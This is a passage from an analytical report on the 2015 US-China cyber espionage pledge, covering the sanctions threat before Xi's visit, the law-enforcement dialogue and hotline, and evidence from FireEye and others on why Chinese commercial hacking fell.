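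The talks ran through the night of Friday 11 September. An unnamed American official told the Post that the two sides had reached "substantial agreement" and enough of a framework for the visit to go ahead undisturbed, which was "clearly" what the Chinese wanted. The administration had been arguing over whether to impose sanctions at once or use the threat of them to win concessions, according to GigaLaw's *Obama Administration Debates Cyberwarfare Sanctions Against China* (2015). Those who preferred to use the threat could now point to a result. Hackett (2015), in *Obama administration will hold China sanctions after all*, reported on 16 September that the White House had shelved the sanctions for the visit but might still impose them later.

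China's public position shifted on 15 September, when a foreign ministry spokesman said that China opposed cyber espionage launched from its territory and that anyone who carried it out there "shall be held accountable". At about the same time, the Chinese authorities arrested a handful of hackers they linked to the theft of the personnel records. Obama still kept up the pressure, telling a group of chief executives on 15 September that he was "prepared to take some countervailing actions".

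In the last days, the two sides mostly stated their positions in public. On 21 September Rice said in a speech that hacking for businesses' economic gain "needs to stop". On the 22nd Ben Rhodes, the White House aide, said that the two countries had to start from agreed principles, including that cyber theft would not continue. Xi denied that his government stole commercial secrets "in any form" in a Wall Street Journal interview published the same day, and on the 25th he promised that it would not do so in future.

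### Why the threat was worth more than the sanctions

If the White House had imposed its sanctions in August, China could no longer have avoided them by making a promise. It might well have cancelled the visit or retaliated against American firms. "The one thing about the Chinese is that they always retaliate," a trade lobbyist, Bill Reinsch, told Paletta and Davis. David Dollar, formerly the Treasury's top representative in Beijing, saw that effective sanctions would have to hit major companies, and that these were the most likely to bring retaliation. By holding the sanctions back, the White House could avoid retaliation and still put pressure on China, as long as Beijing thought it might impose them.

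Goldsmith did not find the threat believable. In *More Harmful Public Hand-Wringing on Possible Sanctions Against China for Cyber Theft* (Goldsmith, 2015), written the day after the Post's report, he asked whether Obama would sanction China while its economy was sinking and its president was about to arrive. He expected symbolic measures at most. He wrote that the administration had considered or threatened sanctions for years, and that other countries learned from each story about its indecision that it was not serious.

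Goldsmith was right that the sanctions would not come, but he seems to have underrated the leverage a government has while it is undecided. Because Obama had not yet made up his mind, China had a reason to send Meng to Washington to influence him. China may have considered even a modest chance of sanctions too high in the week of a state visit.

The summit date put much of the pressure on China to sign. A government can usually put off an unwelcome foreign demand by asking for more talks and waiting for attention to move elsewhere. Xi could not do that in September 2015 because he was making his first state visit to the United States, with a 21-gun salute and a state dinner, and sanctions on well-known Chinese companies would have spoiled it in front of the audience at home. The deadline also put pressure on the White House, which wanted the visit to produce a climate statement and new rules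 to stop military aircraft colliding. Hackett cites a Reuters report that officials wanted to avoid "casting a shadow over Xi's visit". A host who wants a good summit is likely to accept a looser text than one who can walk away, which may be part of why the pledge left so much undefined.

As worded, the pledge covers only each government's future conduct. Xi could therefore deny any past theft on 22 September and promise not to commit any in future on the 25th without contradicting himself, and he repeated the denial beside Obama at the announcement. An American demand for an apology or compensation would probably have ended the talks, since China could not have given either without admitting that the indictment was true.

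Washington gave up very little in exchange. It put off the sanctions but never promised to drop them, and Roll Call's *U.S., China Reach "Understanding" on Economic Cyber Espionage* reports that Obama threatened them again at the press conference.

### Other reasons to sign

People who worked on or close to the policy had little doubt that pressure had produced the deal. Carlin credits China's "absolute belief" that the United States was about to sanction some of the companies that had received stolen secrets. Dmitri Alperovitch, whose security firm CrowdStrike tracked Chinese hackers, told the Associated Press the day after the announcement that "the threat of sanctions" got the Chinese to negotiate. James Lewis thought the previous year's indictments had also helped, because China had found them unpleasant and did not want to repeat the experience.

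These are informed opinions, but none of the three men witnessed China's decision. Carlin had also pushed the indictment through against resistance, which gave him a strong motive to believe it had worked. He doesn't explain how he knew what Beijing believed. He may have seen intelligence on it, or he may have inferred it, as anyone could, from the speed of Meng's trip.

China's sudden acceptance of the American distinction between commercial theft and other spying is better evidence. Glaser and Vitello report that some Chinese analysts privately criticised Xi for accepting it, which they would probably not have done if the concession had been worthless.

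China may still have given up little by signing, since it admitted no past theft and the text gave the Americans no right to check compliance. Britain obtained the same promise a month later with no comparable threat on record. That could mean China never conceded much by making the promise, or that it did so only the first time.

Xi also had domestic reasons to sign. The PLA was once involved in an estimated 20,000 businesses, from pharmaceutical firms to brothels, and Chinese leaders had been trying since the late 1990s to get its officers out of trade. Xi pushed harder than his predecessors, and in January 2015 investigators were looking into 16 senior officers for corruption. A military unit building a private database for a steel company looks much like the kind of side business he wanted to end. If so, the pledge committed him to forbid something he already disliked. Trevor Nagel, a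 lawyer quoted by the Associated Press, said China also had valuable intellectual property of its own to protect by then.

Daniel McWhorter of FireEye takes this argument furthest. He told MIT Technology Review that the agreement was feasible for the Chinese "because they had already changed direction". In the same article, Lewis similarly said that China was living up to the deal because it wanted to modernise the PLA and reduce corruption. This need not contradict what he had said about the indictments a year earlier, because in 2015 he was explaining why China signed, and in 2016 why it was keeping its word.

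Xi's domestic motives help explain why he was willing to make the commitment, but not why he made it in 2015. His campaign against corruption began in 2012, and Obama had been asking for a commitment since Sunnylands in 2013. The campaign and Obama's requests overlapped for more than two years without producing a pledge. If Xi had only wanted to discipline his own army, he could have done so quietly, without sending a Politburo member to negotiate through the night over an American formula.

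The two presidents' previous summit, in Beijing in November 2014, suggests that officials' desire for something to announce would not have been enough without the threat of sanctions, though one earlier summit is thin evidence. That summit produced a memorandum on encounters between the two militaries but no promise about hacking. The sanctions order did not exist yet, and China was still angry about the indictment.

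The indictment's contribution is much harder to determine. On its own, it ended the talks. It may have helped later by making the sanctions threat more believable, since Washington had already done something most people thought it would never do and accepted the consequences. Carlin credits the PLA case, the Su Bin case and the sanctions order together, and the American evidence isn't enough to separate their effects. Chinese records might be, but none have become public. In public, Beijing has referred to dialogue and an "important consensus".

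This evidence concerns only why China signed. Observed intrusions had been falling for more than a year before the Post wrote about sanctions in August 2015, so the threat cannot have started that decline. Because the threat was timed to a state visit, it also gave Xi much more reason to make a promise before he arrived than to keep it after he went home.

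## What did the High-Level Joint Dialogue do?

The High-Level Joint Dialogue gave police and cyber officials in the two countries a regular way to ask each other for help. It met three times between December 2015 and December 2016. A broader body then replaced it and met once. The dialogue seems to have worked reasonably well for crimes that neither government wanted to defend, such as online fraud and the sale of child abuse images. It had no good way to handle accusations that the Chinese state was behind a theft, the problem the 2015 pledge was meant to address.

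### Who attended, and what they reviewed

Attorney General Loretta Lynch and Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson chaired the dialogue for the United States, joined by officials from the State Department and the National Security Council. Their counterpart was Guo Shengkun, China's minister of public security, who headed the national police. The Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015) shows that the MSS and the other Chinese agencies named in the September agreement attended. Officials from the Communist Party's political and legal committee and the ministries of foreign affairs and information technology also came, but nobody from the PLA did.

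The agreement assigned the dialogue to review responses to requests for help. If the FBI traced an attack to a server in Shanghai, for example, it could ask the Chinese police for the server's records, and ministers could later ask why the answer had been late or useless. Lynch and Johnson described a more ambitious role in *Joint Statement by Attorney General Loretta E. Lynch*, calling the dialogue "a means of ensuring that these commitments are upheld". The commitments they listed included the pledge against commercial theft. But none of the three meetings produced a public finding on whether either side was keeping that pledge.

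### The three meetings

The first meeting took place in Washington on 1 December 2015. The Department of Justice's *Second U.S.-China Cybercrime and Related Issues High Level Joint Dialogue* (2016) describes the second meeting, held in Beijing on 14 June 2016. The Diplomat (2016) reported that Lynch and Johnson stayed home because of the mass shooting in Orlando, and that Suzanne Spaulding, an under secretary at Homeland Security, co-chaired in their place. The ministers met again in Washington on 7 December 2016, a month after Donald Trump's election, and the Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016) gives the results.

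| | December 2015 | June 2016 | December 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for help | Guidelines on what a request should contain and how soon to answer it | Plan for a workshop on legal assistance | Continued use of a joint status report on cases |
| Tabletop exercise | Planned for spring 2016 | Held in April; another planned before the next meeting | Not mentioned |
| Hotline | Rules to be settled before the next meeting | Rules agreed; test due before September | Launched |
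| Crimes named for cooperation | Child exploitation, theft of trade secrets, fraud, terrorist use of technology | Theft of intellectual property, child pornography, terrorist use of technology, email scams, firearms sales | Hacking, fraud, child pornography, terrorist use of technology, drug and firearms sales on hidden websites |

In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through how they would respond to an imagined incident. The April 2016 exercise was meant to teach each side which of the other's agencies had the authority to act, and under what procedures. This goal was modest but useful, since an American investigator who doesn't know which Chinese office can seize a server will probably send the request to the wrong one.

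The regular meetings also gave officials deadlines. They had to settle the hotline's rules before the next meeting, and they did. Network security experts held a seminar in China in August 2016, and by December the two sides were proposing to exchange samples of malicious software regularly and to tell each other whether the samples were useful.

However, much of the December text lists what both sides "plan", "seek" or "intend" to do, and Nextgov's *US-China Cyber Dialogue to Continue Under Trump* (2016) observed that it largely affirmed existing practice. The two sides also recommended one meeting a year, although the presidents had agreed on two.

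The June statement gives priority to fighting "cyber-enabled intellectual property (IP) theft for commercial gain", along with email scams and gun sales. This treats the theft as a crime by private individuals that the police of both countries want to stop. The approach makes sense for freelance hackers, but not for those working for China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), because the MSS is part of the delegation that the Americans are asking for help. In December the two governments repeated their own promise to refrain from such theft, but they set up no procedure for discussing a suspected breach.

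### The experts group on norms

The senior experts group met separately, in Washington on 11 May 2016. Christopher Painter, the State Department's cyber coordinator, led the American side, and Wang Qun, the Chinese foreign ministry's head of arms control, led the Chinese side. *China, US talk cyber standards* (Chen, 2016) lists both countries' defence ministries among the participants. China was therefore willing to send defence officials to discuss principles, though it had sent none to the December meeting on actual cases.

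The group discussed international law, voluntary norms and confidence-building measures, according to *US Focusing Intently on China's Cyber Commitments* (Ching, 2016). American officials declined to engage in "grading" China's record on its commitments. The Chinese foreign ministry said the group would meet again within six months (The Fiscal Times, 2016), but no second meeting seems to have taken place. When the two governments restated the 2015 agreement in October 2017, they retained the promise to promote norms but left out the group.

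### Did anyone use the hotline?

The hotline was to connect officials up to the level of ministers, according to Chen's *Consensus reached on cybercrime* (2015). China's Ministry of Public Security reported in August 2016 that the line was working, according to Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*. The ministers welcomed its launch that December.

The two sides also set up an email address for routine contact, which took almost nine months and drew some mockery. At off-the-record talks in Beijing in January 2017, Chinese participants said the address had since handled more than 2,000 incidents, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Continued Importance of the U.S.-China Cyber Dialogue* (2017). That is about nine a day if the address opened in June 2016. The number comes only from the Chinese side, but it is believable because the incidents were mostly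 botnets (networks of hijacked computers), counterfeit sites and website flaws, which technicians can handle without asking a minister.

There is no comparable evidence that a minister ever used the hotline during a serious dispute. Herb Lin, a scholar of cyber policy, doubted in 2015 that it would help much. emptywheel's *Obama and Xi Set Up a Red CyberPhone* quotes him as pointing out that the Chinese military had sometimes failed to answer even routine tests of its own line to the Pentagon. The 2008 agreement on that military line gives a government 48 hours or more to respond to a request for a call (Fortune, 2023). Kristen Gunness, a policy analyst, recalled that no one answered an American call during an incident in March 2009.

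Lin also noted that the cyber hotline seemed to cover only crime, not national security. An intrusion serious enough to need an urgent call between ministers would probably raise suspicions that a government was involved, so it might fall outside the hotline's scope. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) report in *Before the first AI crisis* that American officials announced plans for an AI risk incident line before the September 2026 summit. Its designers will have to decide whether it covers governments' own actions.

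### The arrests of 2015

China's most dramatic act of cooperation came before the dialogue first met. On 9 October 2015 the Washington Post reported that China had arrested a handful of hackers shortly before Xi's visit, at the request of the United States. American officials had given China a list of people suspected of stealing companies' secrets. According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal, a source said the officials had told China to "round them up" to show that it was serious.

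Brookings' *Does America want China arresting hackers?* considered this a concrete step. Chinese police had announced about 15,000 arrests for cybercrime that August, but the victims in such cases were Chinese. The Post called the new arrests unprecedented. That seems too strong, since Krebs on Security (2015) pointed out that Beijing had arrested hackers under American pressure before.

By December China was linking the arrests it made before the visit to the theft of the federal personnel records, but it is unclear whether these were the same people. This matters because only the arrest of someone who stole trade secrets would be evidence about whether China was keeping its pledge.

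The two sides discussed the theft of the personnel records at their first meeting, and China's state news agency Xinhua announced afterwards that it had turned out to be "a criminal case rather than a state-sponsored cyber attack". American officials had suspected the MSS, which was part of the Chinese delegation. *China Claims OPM Hack was "Criminal"* (Poplin, 2015) quotes one official saying that China had a history of arresting people "for things they didn't do". Other officials thought the hackers might have been MSS contractors who acted on their own but knew the ministry would want the data.

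By the end of 2015 China had not publicised the arrests at home and Washington had not confirmed them. Segal reported that security experts with contacts among Chinese hackers had suggested that those arrested supplied malware to the PLA but were not its own operators. If so, China gave up some suppliers and protected its officers. The arrests suggest that Xi would make concessions for a smooth visit, but they are poor evidence that his police would investigate the army or the MSS.

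### Why accusations against the state were different

The Brookings article describes how a request for help could expose a covert operation. Suppose China asks for American help with ten intrusions. The Americans recognise eight as ordinary crimes, one as connected with human rights communications, and one as a covert American operation against the Chinese military. If they help with only the eight crimes, they all but reveal to China that they were behind the covert operation. China would face the same problem if the Americans asked about Chinese operations. Each government therefore had reason to keep its intelligence operations out of the dialogue, even if it sincerely wanted to catch criminals.

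Ordinary crime raises no such difficulty, and the two countries had worked together on it before. Some years before the dialogue began, New York prosecutors thanked the Ministry of Public Security for its extensive help in a nine-month undercover investigation of child pornography, according to the International Business Times. The dialogue made such help more regular, but it is hard to judge by how much because the outcome statements give no number of joint cases, arrests or convictions.

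U.S. officials raised political complaints outside the dialogue. When Guo came to Washington in December 2016, Susan Rice, the national security adviser, met him separately to object to China's new cybersecurity law, according to CyberScoop's *U.S. moves ahead on anti-cybercrime cooperation with Chinese*.

### The 2017 replacement

Trump and Xi reorganised their governments' talks when they met at Mar-a-Lago in April 2017. The Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue, one of four new bodies, replaced the High-Level Joint Dialogue. The new dialogue met on 4 October 2017, with Guo still chairing for China opposite Attorney General Jeff Sessions and acting Homeland Security Secretary Elaine Duke.

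According to the Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue*, hacking was now one of four subjects, along with drugs, fugitives and the return of Chinese citizens whom the United States had ordered to leave. Both sides reaffirmed the 2015 pledge, declared that the earlier dialogue's documents remained valid and promised to make full use of the hotline. They set no deadlines on hacking, but on deportations they gave themselves three months to finish a procedure for issuing travel documents within 30 days of identifying a person.

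At this meeting, the Justice Department asked China to help investigate Boyusec, a company in Guangzhou, and stop its activities. The request tested the channel better than anything before it. In September a grand jury had secretly indicted three men from the company for hacking Siemens, Moody's Analytics and Trimble, a maker of GPS technology. "We received no meaningful response," a department spokesperson told CyberScoop (*DOJ reveals indictment against Chinese cyberspies that stole U.S. business secrets*), and the department made the charges public in late November.

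Security researchers believed that Boyusec worked for the MSS, but the indictment did not mention the Chinese government. The department had presented the case as ordinary crime, which the dialogue was set up to handle, and China still did not help. Eight weeks is a short time for a foreign police force to act on a complicated request, and only the American side has described what happened. Even so, a government that wanted to help could at least have sent a serious reply.

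The episode also shows how an agreed channel for requesting help can add to a pledge. Without one, China could have complained that Washington had gone to the press before going to the Chinese police. Because the Americans had asked first, they could cite China's silence as their reason for publishing the charges. This helped them in a public argument, but it did not make China answer. The channel had no neutral member who could rule on the case, and there was no penalty for ignoring a request.

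### How the channel lapsed

At semi-official talks in November 2017, American officials and scholars expressed concern to their Chinese counterparts about "backsliding" on the pledge. Segal (2017), in *An Update on U.S.-China Cybersecurity Relations*, considered this a mild warning and heard no Chinese response. The Chinese participants were also unwilling to discuss military cyber operations, partly, he thought, because of lingering anger over the 2014 indictment of the PLA officers.

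The October statement had expressed hope for another meeting in 2018. In July of that year, the State Department said only that it "may" pursue further dialogue (Mitchell 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*). By October 2018, the wider relationship had soured and China had pulled out of the parallel talks on diplomacy and security. The Diplomat's *Another US-China Dialogue Bites the Dust* (2018) described another meeting of the law enforcement dialogue as hard to imagine. The dialogue apparently never met again, though neither government seems to have formally ended it. A Department of Justice paper from 2020 or later still lists better Chinese responses to requests for legal assistance as a goal.

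The two governments have since talked about state hacking at least once, in secret. At a half-day meeting in Geneva in December 2024, the Americans raised Volt Typhoon, a series of intrusions into American ports, water utilities and airports. Paganini (2025), in *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that Wang Lei, a foreign ministry official, linked the hacks to American military support for Taiwan. His remarks were indirect, but most of the Americans present took them as an admission. Wang could probably say this because he was a diplomat speaking in private, whereas a police minister drafting a joint press release with the Americans could hardly have done so.

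Police cooperation has revived more openly. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, met China's public security minister, Wang Xiaohong, in Beijing in July 2026. Li (2026) reports in *FBI director meets China's public security chief in Beijing on crime crackdown* that the agenda covered drugs, online fraud, child pornography, money laundering and fugitives. The published agenda did not include hacking by governments. According to Xinhua's *China-U.S. law enforcement cooperation yields tangible results* (2026), the two countries and the United Arab Emirates caught 276 suspects in a joint operation against fraud in Dubai. In October 2026, when a reporter asked about new American accusations of Chinese hacking, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called for "equal-footed dialogue and consultation", according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to build relationship characterized by peace, stability,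 mutual respect* (2026). She did not propose reviving the dialogue that the two presidents had created for this purpose.

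## How far did Chinese commercial hacking fall, and why?

The number of Chinese intrusions that the security company FireEye detected fell by more than 90% between April 2014 and May 2016. Most of that fall came before Obama and Xi announced the 2015 pledge, so the pledge cannot be the main cause. Most likely, the PLA cut back its hacking of foreign companies, partly because the United States had exposed and charged its officers and partly because Xi was tightening his control of the army. The MSS, whose hackers were better at hiding, seems to have taken over some of the work. The figures cover intrusions of every kind, because nobody has published a count of commercial hacking alone.

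### What FireEye counted

*Redline Drawn*, a June 2016 study by FireEye, reviewed 72 hacking groups that the company suspected of operating in China or serving Chinese state interests. It found 262 network compromises (successful remote entries into a victim's network) between early 2013 and mid-2016. Of these, 182 hit American organisations and 80 hit organisations in 25 other countries, most often Britain and Japan. One of the victims was a private Chinese conglomerate.

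The company drew on break-ins its Mandiant investigators had examined, customer networks it monitored, and data from its detection products. It assigned intrusions to groups using small clues, such as the language settings in malicious software, the hours the hackers worked and the servers they used. It described China's hackers as a mix of government and military units, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, and it often could not tell how far the government directed a particular intrusion.

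FireEye counted all break-ins alike, whether the target was a government agency or a manufacturer, and whether the hackers were looking for missile designs or price lists. It often could not tell commercial from national-security espionage because it could not see who ended up using the data. Its total therefore includes both thefts that the pledge forbids and spying that the pledge allows, and FireEye did not estimate the share of each.

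The hacking continued, with thirteen groups breaking into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. In April and May 2016, three of them got into four firms that make semiconductors or the chemicals used in them. Another group collected files on navigation software at an American technology company, apparently to steal them. Others planted backdoors, hidden ways to get in again, at an American healthcare organisation and a company that provides services to the US government. Hackers also prepared to steal files from a European consulting firm about technology used in American military projects.

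These companies look like natural targets for a commercial spy, but FireEye did not report seeing any company's designs or plans leave a network after the pledge. Its analysts told CyberScoop that the semiconductor hackers were after valuable intellectual property. They inferred this from the choice of target and from a 2012 case in which one of the same groups went after a researcher's computer at a chip company.

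### Most of the fall came before the pledge

FireEye published its monthly figures only as a chart. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* gives the numbers for three months. Chua (2017) estimated the rest by eye in a Naval Postgraduate School master's thesis, *2015 U.S.–China Cyber Agreement*. The last column below shows how much of the total fall, from about 70 to about 3, had happened by each month.

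| Month | Active compromises (approximate) | Context | Share of the fall complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | 70 | The month before the PLA indictment | 0% |
| December 2014 | 35 | Seven months after it | 52% |
| July 2015 | 40 | Two months before the pledge | 45% |
| August 2015 | 15 | Sanctions plan leaked on the 30th | 82% |
| September 2015 | 10 | Pledge announced on the 25th | 90% |
| May 2016 | 3 | Last month on the chart | 100% |

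The total fall was about 95%. Other accounts give lower figures. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reports 90%, and an Atlantic Council panel covered by MeriTalk gave about 80%. Sources also disagree about the date of the peak. MIT Technology Review puts it in September 2013, but gives the same height of just over 70, so the calculation hardly changes. On any of these accounts, between 80% and 90% of the fall came before the two presidents spoke.

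The decline came in two drops. Active compromises halved in the second half of 2014, then stopped falling and were slightly higher in July 2015 than in December 2014. They then fell from about 40 to about 10 in two months. A complete explanation has to account for both drops.

Chua argues that the pledge still mattered because it sped up the decline. Active compromises fell by 57% in the nine months up to August 2015 and by 70% in the nine months from September. But the 70% figure is a drop from ten to three, and two or three more intrusions in May 2016 would have made the later decline the smaller one. He also points out that the monthly count varied much less after September 2015, but a count already close to zero has little room to vary.

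The chart shows the compromises active in each month, including those that had begun earlier. Chua fitted a straight trend line to the counts, and its average over the 40 months is about 43. That makes about 1,700 monthly entries for only 262 compromises, which suggests that an average intrusion stayed on the chart for six or seven months. At that rate, about six of the 40 intrusions active in July 2015 would have ended by August, but at least 25 did. Either the hackers abandoned many networks at about the same time, which would look a lot like an order from above, or security teams found and expelled an unusual number of them. These are rough estimates from a chart, so they give reason to suspect such an order but don't prove there was one.

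### What FireEye could have missed

FireEye saw mainly its own customers' networks and the break-ins that companies asked it to investigate. It did not publish how many networks it watched each month, so nobody can turn its counts into a rate. Oren Falkowitz, a former NSA analyst who ran a competing firm, called the evidence "a small sample size" in The Christian Science Monitor's *Are China's hackers shying away from US targets?* FireEye's counts would also have fallen if Chinese hackers had moved on to companies it did not protect.

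Companies often discover an intrusion months after it begins, so some break-ins from the previous winter were probably still undiscovered when FireEye finished its study in June 2016. That would make the end of the chart too low, but it cannot explain the halving in late 2014, because intrusions from that period had about eighteen months to surface.

The hackers may also have become harder to detect. Washington Free Beacon's *State Department Report Says Chinese Cyber Attacks 'Ongoing'* describes a report in which a State Department advisory council suggested that FireEye might be missing new methods of attack. Some Chinese groups did switch to stealthier tools after researchers exposed their old ones. FireEye concluded that the threat was "less voluminous but more focused, calculated", and still successful.

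One reason to believe the fall was real is that FireEye had no commercial interest in finding it, since the company sold protection against these hackers. In August 2016 it announced that it would lay off about a tenth of its staff, and its executives blamed the downturn in Chinese activity, according to MIT Technology Review. Executives with poor sales have a motive to blame something outside the company, but this explanation made their own product seem less necessary.

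### The attempts that CrowdStrike blocked

The security company CrowdStrike reported in October 2015 that Chinese hackers were ignoring the pledge. It said its software had blocked attempts on five American technology companies and two pharmaceutical companies in three weeks (Menn, 2015, *China tried to hack U.S. firms even after cyber pact*). Addady (2015) counts 11 attempts on CrowdStrike's timeline, the first on 26 September, the day after the announcement, when Xi was still in the United States.

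CrowdStrike linked the hackers to the Chinese government partly through their servers and software, and argued that breaking into technology and drug companies was mainly useful for stealing trade secrets. emptywheel's *CloudStrike's Own Announcement Makes It Clear It Doesn't Have Proof of Ongoing* (2015) objected that the software had stopped the hackers before they took anything, so no one could trace how stolen files were used. Governments also have security reasons to break into technology companies, as the NSA did at Huawei. Even drug companies can be security targets, since a leaked American cable from 2009 listed more than 25 pharmaceutical sites as critical infrastructure. FireEye, which was watching some of the same hackers, called it "premature" to conclude that this was economic espionage.

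That criticism is correct about the lack of proof, though commercial theft is still the most natural explanation for two attempts on drug companies. The report's larger weakness is that CrowdStrike gave no comparable figure for the weeks before the pledge, so eleven attempts in three weeks could have been a large drop or no drop at all. The report also doesn't contradict FireEye's chart, because FireEye counted successful entries while CrowdStrike counted failed attempts.

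CrowdStrike later changed its assessment. In October 2016 its co-founder, Dmitri Alperovitch, called the decline in Chinese economic espionage "the biggest success we've had in this arena in 30 years", as Chua recounts. When Obama said that December that the espionage had shrunk but not ended, Alperovitch replied that the company's evidence confirmed this.

### What officials and other counts add

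American officials were slow to reach the same view. In November 2015 Bill Evanina, the head of US counterintelligence, said he had seen "no indication" from American companies that Chinese espionage had diminished, according to Time. In February 2016 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the pledge's effect on economic espionage remained to be seen (The Diplomat, 2016). Michael Rogers, the head of the NSA, testified in April that hacking from China had declined.

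In January 2017, the written testimony *Foreign Cyber Threats to the United States* (Clapper, Lettre and Rogers, 2017) described Chinese cyber activity as "at reduced levels", but did not confirm that anyone had used stolen data for commercial gain. *Worldwide Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community* (Coats, 2017) reported that by May the volume of activity was "significantly lower" than before the September 2015 commitments.

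These statements support FireEye's finding less than they seem to. Both 2017 documents attribute the observation to private-sector security experts, and Clapper's 2016 testimony relied on the same kind of source. The officials may have had secret evidence that agreed, but their public statements partly repeated FireEye's own finding.

Other counts are of little help. The FBI said in July 2015 that its economic espionage cases had risen 53% in a year, with China the biggest offender, though FireEye's chart was mostly below its peak in that period. But a case can concern a theft from years before, and economic espionage also includes employees who carry files out of the building.

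Chua complains that almost everyone writing about the fall cites the same FireEye study, so he looked for independent figures. In Hackmageddon, a public log of cyberattacks, the monthly average rose from 73 in 2014 to 85 in 2015 and 88.5 in 2016. He takes the slower growth in 2016 as a sign of Chinese restraint. This inference is weak because the log covers attackers worldwide, and he had to assume that everyone except China behaved as before. He also cites the telecoms company Verizon, whose yearly count of espionage incidents fell from 548 to 247 and then rose to 328, but that count doesn't separate out China either.

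The security firm Symantec provided better evidence of a decline when it reported in April 2017 that its detections of Chinese espionage software had "dropped considerably" after the agreement. Symantec has different customers and sensors from FireEye, so the two firms are unlikely to have missed the same attacks. However, Symantec published no monthly numbers, so its report does not show when the drop began.

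### Six explanations and what each predicts

Most people who have studied the fall think several causes worked together. The causes are still worth separating because each should have left a different pattern.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| American pressure, especially the indictment | A fall soon after May 2014, mainly among PLA hackers |
| The pledge | A fall from late September 2015, in commercial theft, in countries that had China's promise |
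| Xi's clean-up and reorganisation of the PLA | A gradual fall from 2013 in work for companies, in every country, while military spying goes on |
| Transfer of the work to the MSS | PLA hackers go quiet while MSS hackers keep breaking into companies |
| Better concealment | Fewer visible intrusions against every kind of target, in every country |
| A pause for the summit | A sharp drop in summer 2015 and a rebound after Xi goes home |

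### The timing

The first drop fits the May 2014 indictment of the five PLA officers. FireEye dates the decline from the middle of that year, and Chua found a fall in every month from August to December. Roll Call's *Chinese Military Reduced American Hacks American After Indictments* (2015) cites a November 2015 Washington Post report in which current and former officials said the PLA had not substantially returned to commercial hacking since the charges. One of these officials, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *China's Military Has Reduced Cyber Espionage Attacks*, more cautiously described a very significant decrease "for a period of time", after which activity stayed below its old level. That matches the halving and partial recovery on FireEye's chart.

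The officials worked for the government that had brought the charges, so they had a reason to credit the charges with the decline. Still, the timing of the decline is hard to explain otherwise. Mandiant had exposed the same PLA unit in February 2013, yet visible intrusions were higher fourteen months later, so publicity alone evidently did not make the army stop.

Xi's reforms fit the timing of the decline less well. He was already attacking corruption in January 2013, more than a year before the peak, and he took charge of a new national committee on internet security in February 2014. The big reorganisation of the PLA, which moved its cyber units into a new Strategic Support Force, came on 31 December 2015, when the decline was nearly over. An anti-corruption campaign in a large army can take a year or two to reach a hacking unit in Shanghai, so the timing doesn't rule it out. But the campaign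 doesn't explain why the decline began in the summer of 2014.

FireEye manager Mike Oppenheim suggested in FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* that merging so many units might have caused an "administrative lull". This could explain why the count stayed low in early 2016. It also implies that hacking would pick up again once the new organisation settled down.

The indictment may have reduced hacking by helping Xi carry out his reforms. Goldsmith (2016), in *U.S. Attribution of China's Cyber-Theft Aids Xi's Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts*, suggests that Xi learned from American exposure what some of his own units were doing on the side. John Carlin, whose division brought the charges, had made a similar point at Harvard, saying that perhaps not everyone in the Chinese government knew what everyone else was doing. On this account, Xi used American information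 to discipline people he already wanted to control, rather than giving in to American pressure, which Goldsmith thinks was never heavy.

The idea explains why hacking could fall so much after the indictment of five men who would never stand trial. It would also explain why the 2013 report had less effect, if Beijing found a formal accusation by another government harder to ignore than a company's research. There is no direct evidence for it, though. Michael Chertoff, a former US homeland security secretary, thought Chinese leaders might instead have known about the side jobs and ignored them, then told the hackers to be less obvious.

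The second drop, in the summer of 2015, came too early to have been caused by the pledge, and mostly too early to have been caused by the leaked sanctions plan. Its timing does fit the approach of Xi's state visit, and FireEye thought that China might have arranged it to avoid bad publicity during the summit. Reuters' *Chinese computer hackers hit pause ahead of Obama summit* (2015) reported that Mandiant's founder, Kevin Mandia, had noticed a slowdown, judging by "how often my phone has been ringing". Executives at the security firms Cylance and Trend Micro had seen it too, but CrowdStrike had not.

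FireEye's count kept falling that autumn, and more than a year later the officials still assessed that intrusions were down, which suggests that China had not merely paused for the visit. The hackers whom CrowdStrike blocked on 26 September evidently had not paused even for the summit. China may have cut back for the visit and then found it convenient, or prudent, to keep intrusions at the lower level.

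The pledge probably did more to keep the number of intrusions low than to bring it down, although nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Intrusions had stopped falling in the first half of 2015, so there was no established trend that would have taken them to almost nothing anyway. After September, a return to the old level would have broken Xi's public promise.

### The targets

The best evidence against concealment as the main cause is that detected Chinese hacking fell in the United States and Britain but rose in Russia. Hackers who had learned to hide would have been harder to detect in Russia as well. Costin Raiu of Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security company, told Dark Reading that Chinese-speaking groups "completely went silent" in the United States and Britain after the two countries' agreements with Beijing. Over two months, his company saw a 300% increase in these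 groups' attacks on Russian targets. Segal cites Kaspersky's later finding that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016.

Some groups switched from American targets to targets in other countries. Reuters reported in 2016 that one known as Mirage or APT15 had stopped attacking American energy companies and turned to government and diplomatic targets in Russia and former Soviet republics. FireEye tracked a group that had broken into several American organisations up to 2014. The group then attacked organisations in Taiwan, India and Japan instead, though it still used hacked American servers as a base.

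Chinese hacking fell in America and Britain, which had China's promise, but attacks on Russia grew, although Russia also endorsed the rule at the G20 in November 2015. The difference is therefore weak evidence that the pledge worked. Many of the new targets were governments and armed forces, which is what one would expect if Xi had put army hackers back to military work, with or without a pledge.

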